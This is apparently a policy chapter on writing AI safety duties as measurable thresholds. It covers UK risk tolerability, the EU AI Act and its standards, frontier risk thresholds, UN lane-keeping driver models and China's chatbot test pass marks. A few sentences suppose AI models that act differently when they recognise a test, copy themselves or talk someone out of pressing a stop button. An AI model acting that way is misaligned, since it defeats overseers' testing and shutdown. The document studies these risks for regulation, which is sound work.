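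HSE calls these figures guidelines, "not intended to be rigid benchmarks", and they rarely decide a case. In 1999/2000 the death rate in construction was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers. Gas incidents killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in the mid to late 1990s, which is below even the broadly acceptable level, yet HSE continued to enforce firmly because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks. Most of the duty's practical content comes from good practice. HSE expects companies to adopt recognised precautions as a minimum, whatever their risk estimates, and considers other options when good practice is missing or inadequate. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors on ALARP but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

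The figures matter most in planning advice. HSE advises against most housing developments of significant size near a hazardous chemical plant if a hypothetical resident's risk exceeds 10 in a million per year. It does not object on safety grounds if the risk is below 1 in a million, and it looks more closely at cases in between. Planners can apply these thresholds because engineers have methods for estimating how a tank leaks and how far the gas travels.

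For AI, the good-practice part of the British method may be harder to borrow than the numbers. A regulator can insist on a machine guard because there is an established view of what a good one looks like. HSE notes that good practice may be missing where hazards are new or little studied. The company then has to work out its own answer, and HSE expects it to consider only hazards that are a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm. Much would therefore depend on whether loss of control of an AI agent is reasonably foreseeable, and a developer whose own safety policy discusses the possibility would have trouble arguing that it is not.

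### Acceptable residual risk in the AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a risk management process. The risk that remains after their precautions must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. The article gives no figure and does not define "acceptable".

Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), reads the high-risk tier as a version of ALARP, in which providers reduce a risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. The comparison helps explain the tier's structure, but the texts differ. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks by design as far as "technically feasible", without mentioning cost. The British ALARP framework also sets a level of risk that no benefit can normally justify. Article 9 sets no such level, although the Act bans some practices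 outright.

Teichmann also explains that a figure would be hard to write because the Act covers harm to fundamental rights as well as physical injury, and nobody has agreed how much discrimination or loss of privacy is acceptable. Developers make the first choices, and the Act leaves standards bodies and regulators to fill in metrics and acceptable levels over time.

Yet Article 9 does require providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. The provider of the recruitment agent might decide that the agent can wrongly reject at most 2% of qualified applicants. An inspector could check whether the agent meets that limit and whether the provider chose it before testing. The Act doesn't help the inspector decide whether the limit should have been 0.5%. This is a partial solution, since the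 company must commit to a threshold that others can criticise.

### Risk thresholds for advanced AI

Some researchers want authorities or companies to set numerical limits on the large-scale risks of the most capable models. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. The paper contrasts this with a capability threshold, which is a level of ability beyond which a model poses too much risk. A risk threshold is more principled because risk is what people care about, but a capability threshold is easier to check.

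The British figures suggest how small the permitted probabilities would be. HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people is 1 in 5,000 per year, or an expected 0.01 deaths a year. Keeping the same expected deaths for an accident that kills a million people gives a limit of 1 in 100 million per year. This goes well beyond anything HSE endorses, since it regards the criterion as directly applicable only to major industrial installations. But any society at least as averse to huge accidents as to large ones would set its limit at that figure or lower.

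The obvious objection is that nobody can estimate such probabilities for AI well enough. Aircraft engineers have failure rates for valves and computers from years of service. There is no comparable record of AI systems causing catastrophes, so a fault tree would lack reliable inputs. Misuse depends on people who adapt to safeguards, and a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test would make existing test data unreliable. If one competent assessor puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10 million, whether the company complies depends on which one the regulator hires. If the company hires the assessor, it has an incentive to choose the one with the lower estimate.

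Koessler and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do. They think regulators should ultimately set the risk thresholds, which could guide decisions more directly if risk estimates improve. A company that works this way has to write down how it gets from a dangerous capability to an expected harm, and outsiders can challenge each step. Releasing a model also implies a judgment that the risk is acceptable, whether or not anyone writes down a number.

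The aviation figures also began as rough estimates, which gives defenders of thresholds some support. But the British regulator could start from an accident rate, and decades of flying later showed that the method worked. For catastrophic AI there is no such rate to start from, and no tolerable way of collecting one. For now, the intermediate use of thresholds that Koessler and colleagues recommend seems about right. If a statute made a probability the pass mark for release, whether a system passed would depend mostly on who assessed it.

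### A careful driver as the benchmark

Comparing a system with a person avoids having to choose an acceptable probability. The best-developed example is UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021 (United Nations, 2020). It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake a car within its lane. Where the regulation doesn't set a specific requirement, the system must limit risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could.

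An annex to the regulation turns that driver into a calculation. It comes from UNECE, the UN economic commission that hosts these vehicle rules, and covers cases such as a cut-in, where another car suddenly merges in front. The system must avoid the collisions that the simulated driver would have avoided. The annex offers two driver models as guidance, and the first works like this:

1. The other car drifts more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. Up to that point the driver regards the movement as ordinary wandering.
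2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the car begins to slow.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

The driver brakes only if the cars would otherwise collide within two seconds.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and a car doing 20 km/h cuts in. The automated car closes the gap at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second. To avoid a collision, the gap must cover the distance closed while reacting plus the distance closed while braking, v·t + v²/(2a). The reaction takes 1.15 seconds, or 12.8 metres. Braking at 7.6 m/s² takes another 11.1² / (2 × 7.6), or 8.1 metres, for a total of 20.9 metres. Because the brakes take time to reach full force, the car needs about 3.2 metres more, which brings the total to 24.1 metres.

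If the gap was 30 metres when the other car left its wandering zone, the collision was preventable, and an automated car that hits the other car fails. At 15 metres, the collision was unpreventable by this standard. At 22 metres, the driver would have avoided the other car according to the short formula, but would have hit it at a relative speed of about 20 km/h according to the full calculation. UNECE expects automated systems to avoid some of the collisions that count as unpreventable. A system with a total reaction time of half a second would need only about 17 metres to avoid the collision.

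Engineers can run thousands of simulated cut-ins with different speeds and gaps and get a clear result for each. The main weakness is that the simulated driver may not resemble a competent and careful person.

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) checked this against 38 near-crashes from a study that had fitted American volunteers' cars with cameras and radar. In each, another car cut in and the driver braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the movements, removed the human driver's braking and put each model in control of the car. With no braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

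The first model reacted in 34 events and braked later than the real driver in 27 of them, with a median delay of half a second across the 34. It crashed in three events where the real drivers had avoided a collision. All three involved a car moving sideways quickly, and the model's reaction time is the same however fast the other car swerves. The second model, which predicts paths and brakes in proportion to the threat, never crashed. But it braked earlier than the real drivers in 28 of 38 events, and once it braked for a car two lanes away.

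At the closing speed in the example above, the gap shrinks by 5.6 metres in half a second. Under the first model, a crash after a cut-in at 20 metres would count as unpreventable, although a driver who reacted half a second sooner would have avoided it. The second model may instead demand more than careful people can do. The sample is small and includes only events in which the driver braked successfully. That might make human drivers look better than they are, though crashes made up under 0.5% of the events the researchers started from. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was closer to average than to especially careful. A careful driver should do at least as well, so the first model looks too lenient.

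Other driving laws use the comparison without a formula. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", but does not specify how to measure this. The European Union's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles combine the two methods. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, drawing on accident data and the performance of careful drivers where available, and the rules give one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative figure. UN negotiators have since drafted rules for automated driving in general. These still use the competent and careful driver as a yardstick but rely mainly on audits of the manufacturer's safety management and on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. This is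 understandable, since city driving involves far more situations than a motorway cut-in, and nobody has written a driver model for all of them.

### From cars to general-purpose AI

A probability or a human benchmark works for braking because crashes and near-crashes are common enough to study and the physics is simple. Some AI systems share these advantages, especially narrow ones with a physical task, but general-purpose AI mostly lacks them.

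A human comparator would be a flawed standard for the recruitment agent. A tester could give the agent and a panel of experienced recruiters the same 1,000 applications and require the agent to reject no more qualified people than the median recruiter does. But recruiters disagree about who is qualified, whereas people can usually agree on whether two cars collided. If the recruiters discriminate, the benchmark includes their discrimination. An agent with the same error rate as a poor recruiter could also do more harm, because it might turn down the same applicants at hundreds of companies instead of one.

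The comparison with a competent human helps even less with loss of control. A competent employee told to stop work nearly always stops, so the benchmark is close to perfect compliance, and the regulator still has to decide how close is enough. A human employee is also a poor guide to the conduct of a system that runs as thousands of copies and works far faster than its supervisors can read.

Probabilities may still be useful for parts of the problem. A stop button depends on a switch, a network connection and a program that cuts off the model's computing power. Engineers could build a fault tree for those, much as they do for an aircraft, and put a defensible figure on the chance that the stop command never arrives. The same tree would also have to include the chance that a capable agent has already copied itself elsewhere or persuaded somebody not to press the button, and nobody has a failure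 rate for either.

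## Writing the test and the pass mark into the standard

UN Regulation 157 compares a car with a simulated driver. China's national standard for generative AI services, such as chatbots, instead sets a minimum number of test questions and a pass mark. It covers services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public. The standard is a useful case because one can trace a safety duty from a vaguely worded law to a percentage, then work out what meeting that percentage proves.

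### From the 2023 measures to the standard

The general duties are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. Under Article 4, providers must uphold core socialist values, prevent discrimination, and respect intellectual property and other people's rights. They must also take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable. Article 4 includes no method for checking compliance. China Briefing's *How to Interpret China's First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures* explains that services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people face a security assessment and a filing procedure. In practice, this covers most public chatbots.

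In February 2024 TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, turned these duties into numbers in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, known as TC260-003. Providers that file should assess themselves using its methods, or hire an outside agency, and submit the report. Senior managers must sign an in-house report. A provider may depart from a requirement if it proves that its own measure works as well. A report can conclude that a service meets the requirements only partially.

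The national version followed in April 2025 and took effect on 1 November 2025. It is the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), usually cited as GB/T 45654-2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has published an English translation.

A Chinese standard marked only GB (*guobiao*, national standard) is mandatory, like the one the Standardization Administration of China (2026) has scheduled for AI agents. The T in GB/T stands for *tuijian*, or recommended, so companies are formally free to ignore GB/T 45654-2025. But a public chatbot generally needs to complete the filing, and the standard's introduction gives filing as one of its purposes. A company that ignored the standard would have to convince the regulator with other evidence, which few companies are likely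 to prefer.

### The figures

An acceptable answer is one that contains none of 31 listed risks. The list follows Article 4 of the 2023 measures closely:

- eight violations of core socialist values, including inciting subversion, promoting terrorism or obscenity, and spreading harmful falsehoods;
- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial wrongs, such as disclosing trade secrets;
- seven harms to other people's rights and interests, including their health, reputation and privacy;
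- two faults that matter in sensitive services such as medical information: grossly inaccurate answers and useless ones.

The provider then builds banks of test questions, draws random samples from them and compares the results with the pass marks.

| Check | Minimum material | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data | None set | Random sample, no size set | No source with more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
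| Training data, checked by people | None set | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | At least 96% clean |
| Training data, checked by software | Library of 10,000 keywords | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean |
| Acceptable answers | 2,000 questions: 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, 20 for each of the other 14 | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable in both |
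| Refusals | 500 questions that the model should refuse, with 20 for each of the same 17 risks | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Unnecessary refusals | 500 questions that the model should answer, with 20 on each of 13 topics | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Providers should update the question banks at least monthly and the keywords weekly. The requirement in the last row prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses anything sensitive. A chatbot that declined every question would score perfectly on the refusal test and say nothing unacceptable, but it would fail on the 13 topics, which include China's political system, history, gender and health.

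The 90% mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filter blocks a bad answer, and the questions are meant to provoke bad answers. A score of 90% therefore doesn't mean that one in ten ordinary replies is harmful. Only the 90% mark and the 5% limit on data sources appear in the standard's main text. The other pass marks and the sample sizes are in an appendix marked "for reference".

### What a 90% pass mark proves

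Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 randomly drawn questions, and the model passes if it gives 100 bad answers or fewer. If the model has the same probability p of answering each question badly, independently of the others, the tester should expect 1,000p bad answers. The standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically strays from that figure, is √(1,000p(1 − p)).

At a true rate of 8%, the expected count is 80 and the standard deviation is about 8.6. A count above 100 would be more than two standard deviations above the expected count, so the model nearly always passes. At a true rate of exactly 10%, it passes about half the time.

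| True rate of bad answers | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 8% | 99% |
| 9% | 88% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 11% | 17% |
| 12% | 3% |

The test distinguishes a model with a true rate of 8% bad answers from one with 12% quite well, but it is unreliable for rates in between. A regulator who wanted 95% confidence that the true rate was below 10% would have to set the limit at 84 bad answers instead of 100. The test method also does not limit retakes, which weaken the test. A model with a true rate of 11% has a 43% chance of passing at least once in three attempts with fresh questions. These figures assume that the questions are independent. If many of the 1,000 are near copies, the result is less certain than the sample size suggests.

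The refusal test is less precise than the manual check on training data because it uses only 300 questions. It allows 15 failures, so a model that answers 7% of the questions it should refuse still passes about one time in ten. The manual check allows 160 bad items in 4,000, so a data set with 3% bad items nearly always passes and one with 5% nearly always fails.

The software check on training data may prove less, even though it looks stricter, at 98%. Providers must already have filtered all their data, and they may have used the same keywords and classifiers as the check, in which case it will miss the same documents that the filtering missed.

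Showing that a failure is rare takes far more trials. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 1,000 trials without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one.

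A developer can test a chatbot with 30,000 questions, but trials that need a trained human operator are harder to run in such numbers. Under the hypothetical takeover rule, a pass with 198 successes in 200 simulated faults would show only that the failure rate was probably below about 3%.

### Who writes the questions

The Chinese method has advantages. Every provider has to produce the same few numbers from the same minimum sample sizes, and companies know the pass marks before they build anything. Checking also takes little time, since a person who spends a minute on each answer can read 1,000 in about 17 hours.

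The numbers are less comparable than they look, though, because each provider writes its own questions and its own procedures for recognising the 31 risks. Some of these risks, such as "harming the national image", leave a lot to judgment. Two companies that both report 92% may have used questions of very different difficulty and marked the answers differently.

The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but it does not require those questions to be kept separate from the ones used for the assessment. A model trained on all 2,000 questions in the bank could score close to 100% while still answering 20% of unfamiliar risky questions badly. Monthly updates help only if the added questions are really new. A model that recognises test questions might also behave better on them than it does with users.

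9to5Mac (2025) reports that specialised agencies now help Chinese AI companies pass the test, much as tutors prepare students for the SAT. This need not be cheating, since a coached model may also give fewer bad answers outside the test. To find out, someone would have to try the model on questions that neither the company nor the agency had seen. The standard is also meant as a reference for regulators and outside evaluators, so an authority could do this with its own question bank.

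The regulator may already expect more than the minimum. A press report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024) said companies had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model should refuse. Both figures are at least ten times the published minimum.

### One average for 31 risks

The 90% mark also averages over harms that differ greatly in seriousness. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a provider can give each of the seven harms to people's rights and interests the minimum of 20 questions, for a total of 140, or 7% of the bank. A model could fail all 140, including those on endangering someone's health and leaking personal information, and still pass almost every time if its other answers were acceptable. But a model that gave mildly biased answers to 12% of the questions would nearly always fail.

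A separate pass mark for each risk would fix this, but the samples are too small. If a model answers all 20 questions on one risk acceptably, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is still about 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 questions with no failures, or 9,300 across all 31 risks. The published minimum is only 2,000 questions, but companies have reportedly had to prepare far more than 9,300. A regulator could also reduce the number needed by setting strict marks for only the gravest harms.

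### What the test leaves out

The pass marks concern content. An AI agent could delete a company's database and then send a polite, accurate report of the deletion, and the report would contain none of the 31 risks. The refusal tests check whether a model declines to answer a question, so they would not show whether an agent stops when told to.

The standard mentions settings in which control matters more, such as automatic control systems and critical infrastructure. It requires services used there to have protection measures "appropriate to the level of risk and the scenario". This is still a general duty, and under the assessment appendix the tester reviews the provider's technical plans to check that they include such measures.

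TC260-003 told providers to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, but it set no test for any of these abilities. The national standard does not include this warning.

### Revision and enforcement

TC260 released a first draft in October 2023, and the final national standard came out 18 months later. The numbers hardly changed after February 2024. TC260-003 required two software checks on answers, one with keywords and one with classifiers, and the national standard requires only one, but the question banks and pass marks are the same. Models have improved a great deal, so the 90% pass mark is probably easier to reach than it was. Other requirements have loosened. TC260-003 made providers act against users who entered illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day, but the national standard lets providers choose the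 number.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that call an already filed model had completed a simpler registration. The notice does not include refused or withdrawn filings, so it does not show how often the pass marks keep a model off the market.

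There is more evidence of enforcement after release. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* finds that penalties across China have centred on content safety and filing. etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品* (2026) reports that authorities acted against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2026. The campaign's targets included unfiled models and weak content filters. These actions show that skipping the filing carries a risk, but not how closely officials examine the test scores. CSET (2025) considers it unclear how far companies will follow the standards while they rush to release new models.

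The most direct evidence comes from police inspections of filed and registered services in 2026. Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms* (2026) reports that more than 60% of the inspected companies had problems with how they sourced, labelled or used training data, though these companies may not be typical of the industry. The police found that most operators had concentrated on reducing inappropriate answers and lacked verifiable control over outputs and data. This fits the incentive the standard creates, since its most prominent pass mark is for answers. According to ITHome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026), the cybersecurity police also reminded companies that filing is an entry procedure and does not prove that a service is safe.

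One leading developer had left the vetting and training of its outsourced data labellers entirely to suppliers and knew nothing about either. The standard requires training and assessment for these workers, but the test is a review of the provider's own records, so a company that assesses itself can pass with the right records even if the training was poor.

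## Leaving the detail to technical standards: the European Union's method

The EU AI Act states essential requirements for high-risk systems, such as effective human oversight, but has no equivalent of China's 90% pass mark. It leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal in support of a law. A company that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers until somebody shows otherwise. The EU has regulated product safety this way since 1985.

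This division of work suits products such as lifts and toys. Legislators decide that the product must be safe, and engineers who know it write the tests. Standards bodies can also revise a standard more easily than a parliament can amend a statute. For AI, the method had produced only one cited standard by late 2026, which deals with companies' internal procedures.

### From a legal requirement to a cited standard

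The European Commission described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* explains how the drafting works.

1. The Commission sends a standardisation request that lists the legal provisions needing support and sets a deadline. The request for AI went to CEN and CENELEC, two private-law organisations made up of national standards bodies, in May 2023. A revised request followed in June 2025.
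2. A joint committee of the two organisations, called JTC 21, drafts the standards. National bodies appoint its experts. The choice of verb matters, since "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation.
3. An annex, usually called Annex Z, maps the standard's clauses to the legal provisions they support.
4. Interested parties can comment on the draft in a public enquiry, and then the national members vote.
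5. The Commission checks the final text and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. The presumption of conformity starts only at this point.

The European Parliament and member states can still object after citation, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw it.

Annex Z determines how far the presumption reaches. If the annex links a clause to the whole of Article 14, a provider that follows the clause gets the presumption for all of Article 14, even if the clause requires little.

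The Commission hires outside consultants to do the final check of standards for many products, but for AI it has decided to use staff from its AI Office and in-house research centre. They will use the consultants' checklist, under which a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and avoid interpreting the law, and its tests should be reproducible and objectively verifiable.

These criteria are hard to satisfy together when the law is vague. A standard that allowed recruitment tools to wrongly reject at most 2% of qualified applicants would in effect interpret the Act's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy. If the standard set no figure, each provider would choose its own, which is the kind of discretion the checklist is meant to remove.

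In February 2025, about a dozen officials tested the checklist on all the drafts that existed then. They found problems with the level of detail of the technical requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and the standards' structure and scope.

The Commission also considered whether an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, could supply some of the detail. Published in 2023, it sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation, and companies can already be certified to it. The Commission ruled it unsuitable for the Act's duty on quality management because the two differ in their objectives and in what they mean by "risk". The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, whereas ISO management standards define it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. A company could therefore manage its own risks well under ISO/IEC 42001 and pay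 little attention to the people its system affects.

### One citation by the end of 2026

CEN and CENELEC approved their first standard for the Act, EN 18286, in June 2026 and published it in July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. That month, the European Parliament described all the other standards as still in development.

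| Subject | Article of the AI Act | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system (EN 18286) | 17 | Published and cited |
| Risk management | 9 | In development |
| Human oversight | 14 | In development |
| Accuracy and robustness (draft prEN 18229-2) | 15 | In development |

EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* notes that the standard also addresses human oversight and risk management, and that it turns legal requirements into processes that others can verify. This is management-based regulation in Coglianese and Lazer's sense, because verification applies to the company's process. A provider could have an excellent written procedure for testing oversight and still sell a recruitment tool whose users miss most of its mistakes. Under the checklist, requirements on a product's design and properties are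 preferable to requirements on a company, but a quality management standard could hardly meet that preference, since Article 17 is addressed to companies.

CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. Because of the delay, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's duties on high-risk AI. The starting date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the postponement was meant to allow time for the necessary standards and support measures.

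When the Commission proposed the delay, its Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told reporters that the move was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World. The same article mentions media reports that large technology firms had lobbied for looser rules. Missing standards may not have been the only reason for the delay, but they were a real problem, because without them every provider has to devise its own proof of compliance and assessors have to judge each proof separately.

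*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* cites a principle of EU product law that authorities should be able to assess compliance with a legal requirement even when no standard exists. The postponement suggests that the high-risk requirements do not meet this principle, since the EU would otherwise have had a much weaker case for waiting.

The new dates may still be tight. EN 18286 went from approval to citation in about four months. At that pace, a human oversight standard approved in July 2027 would gain its legal effect in November, a few weeks before the duty applies to recruitment tools. Companies that want to design their products around it would have to work from drafts, which can change and give no presumption of conformity.

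According to Mondaq, the amended Act covers high-risk systems already in service on the starting dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that launches its recruitment agent in November 2027 could avoid the oversight and accuracy requirements as long as it makes no significant changes to the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early, though few AI products stay unchanged for long.

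Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if, for instance, the standards bodies miss their deadline or deliver something inadequate. Following these also gives a presumption of conformity. A provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent, whereas it can ignore a harmonised standard without explanation.

The missed deadlines seem to have allowed the European Commission to adopt common specifications, but it wrote in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so. It was considering guidance to fill the gap and would reconsider if the finished standards were deficient. Its reluctance is understandable, since its officials would face the same unsettled questions about metrics and thresholds as JTC 21, with less help from industry.

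By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It was pointing providers to the EU Code of Practice, which cannot give a presumption of conformity. So the EU had not yet applied its main method for making duties testable to the models that raise most of the concern about loss of control.

### Choosing an "appropriate" accuracy

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. The Commission's request to the standards bodies defines accuracy broadly, as a system's ability to perform the task its provider designed it for, and distinguishes this from statistical accuracy, the share of answers that are correct.

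*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* uses the example of apps that check photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. It identifies four choices an assessor would need to make: which metric to use, how to balance several metrics, what data to measure them on, and what threshold to require. Each choice involves both a technical decision and a judgment about acceptable harm.

Invented numbers make the difficulty plain. Suppose 10,000 people each photograph a mole and 20 of them have melanoma.

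| | App that always answers "harmless" | Selective app | Cautious app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| False alarms | 0 | 40 | 300 |
| Correct answers | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.0% |
| Share of alarms that are melanoma | No alarms | 23% | 6% |

The useless app has the highest statistical accuracy of the three. The cautious app has higher recall (the share of real cases that a system finds) than the selective app, at 90% against 60%, but lower precision (the share of alarms that are correct).

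One could combine the two kinds of error by deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one missed melanoma. If that number is U, the cautious app's errors are as bad as 2U + 300 false alarms, and the selective app's are as bad as 8U + 40. The two are equal when U is about 43, so anybody who thinks a missed melanoma is worse than 43 unnecessary trips to a doctor should prefer the cautious app, and anybody who sets U lower should prefer the selective one. No engineering test can determine U. The paper notes that some ethicists would reject the exercise because it weighs a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service.

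Small test sets also give imprecise estimates of recall. Finding 18 of 20 melanomas is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true recall anywhere between about 68% and 99%. Estimating a recall of 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 melanomas, which means about 70,000 photographs at the rate of melanoma in the example. A tester could instead collect images in which melanoma is far more common, but then the share of alarms that are correct would not match ordinary use.

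An average can also hide poor results for some patients, such as people with darker skin. The Act's documentation rules require providers to report accuracy for the groups on which they intend to use a system. But a developer that balances its test data separately by sex, age and ethnicity may still have too few images of, say, older Black women to notice a problem.

The right threshold depends on how the app is used. If a hospital uses it instead of yearly checks by a dermatologist, it should do better than dermatologists. If it only gives the public an extra check between doctor's visits, a lower standard may be enough. In both cases, someone has to decide whether to compare the app with an average specialist or the best one.

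European standards typically avoid hard value judgments, so *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* predicts that the accuracy standard will cover only procedure. The paper concludes that uniform accuracy thresholds cannot work across the AI Act's many high-risk uses.

That is surely right for a single number covering melanoma apps, exam grading and border control, but it is less convincing for one task at a time. A minimum recall for apps that screen the public for melanoma would be contentious, but a medical regulator could set one. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* proposes general standards that define families of tests and sector standards that set thresholds for particular uses. A clinical standard might set minimum rates for detecting disease and for clearing healthy patients, at a stated frequency of the disease.

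The choice has legal consequences because of the presumption of conformity. If the accuracy standard prescribes only a procedure and Annex Z links it to the whole accuracy requirement, the provider of the selective app could follow every step, record its reasons, set a minimum recall of 55% and be presumed to have "appropriate" accuracy. An authority that disagreed would have to show why 55% is too low, with no published figure to rely on. A carefully drafted Annex Z could prevent this by excluding the adequacy of the threshold from the presumption. Providers would then get less of the certainty that is their main reason for following a standard.

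### Choosing what a system must withstand

Robustness also requires deciding which disturbances to test. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, ask which aspect of performance must stay stable and which input changes it must withstand. They compare two published studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images.

In one study, researchers built a classifier for kidney cancer from tissue slides and tested it on images deliberately manipulated with six attack methods, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a classifier for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on American X-rays to see whether it still worked for a different population. Both groups measured the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, and compared it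 before and after the change in images.

Either test is a reasonable reading of "robust", but a classifier could pass either one and fail the other. It might, for example, resist tampering but fail on patients from another country. If a standard told providers only to test against relevant disturbances, a company would have some incentive to choose the ones its system handles well. The tests also need a limit on how far performance may fall, and neither the Act nor any adopted standard sets one.

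Tamponi and colleagues think the planned standards fall short of what the Commission requested, which was concrete, verifiable specifications that include testing procedures. Under the request, a standard that cannot cover every purpose should at least offer a range of technical options and guidance on when to use them. The Commission's research centre, however, has recommended a small number of general requirements, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary, and still expects the requirements to be prescriptive enough to use. Tamponi and colleagues consider doing both hardly feasible. The existing international work on robustness also deals almost entirely with neural networks.

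One proposal is to build sector standards on the general ones and have the standards bodies maintain a repository of recommended tests that providers could add to. The repository would keep pace with research much better than a document that takes three years to write. Its weakness is that the presumption of conformity attaches only to a text that the Commission has checked and cited, so a newly added test would be only advice. Providers facing a fine will probably prefer an old test with legal protection to a better one without it.

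### Who writes the standards, and who can read them

People usually expect a public body to make choices such as how many false alarms equal one missed cancer. Under the EU's method, a private committee either makes these choices or leaves them to the provider, which has intensified an old dispute about how open the committees should be.

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on the status of harmonised standards twice in the past decade. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) began as an Irish dispute over stone filling that contained pyrite and damaged a youth centre. The Court held that a cited harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private organisation wrote it. It relied on the Commission's duty to monitor the standards bodies' work in detail and check their final drafts.

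In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of some harmonised standards, and the Commission had refused. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure and overturned a 2021 ruling that had favoured the Commission (Euronews, 2024).

Standards bodies normally sell their documents. The German body DIN (2026) lists the draft of EN 18286 at prices from €149.80. That is a small sum for a software company, but the expense adds up for anyone who needs a whole set of standards to check a claim. Tamponi and colleagues observe that copyright keeps the standards' definition of robustness from the public, so researchers often use other definitions.

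In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work of JTC 21. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working documents. The European Commission (2025) had earlier told the group in a letter that it was "not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produce.

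The European Commission accepted more responsibility in its reply to the Ombudsman, acknowledging its duties to monitor the process and check the result. It noted that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. But it maintained that the drafting belongs to the standards bodies and that it may not interfere with technical content that meets the legal aims. It argued that the 2024 judgment covers only cited standards, because a draft has no legal effect. It also argued that it would have to refuse requests for minutes and preparatory papers, because disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

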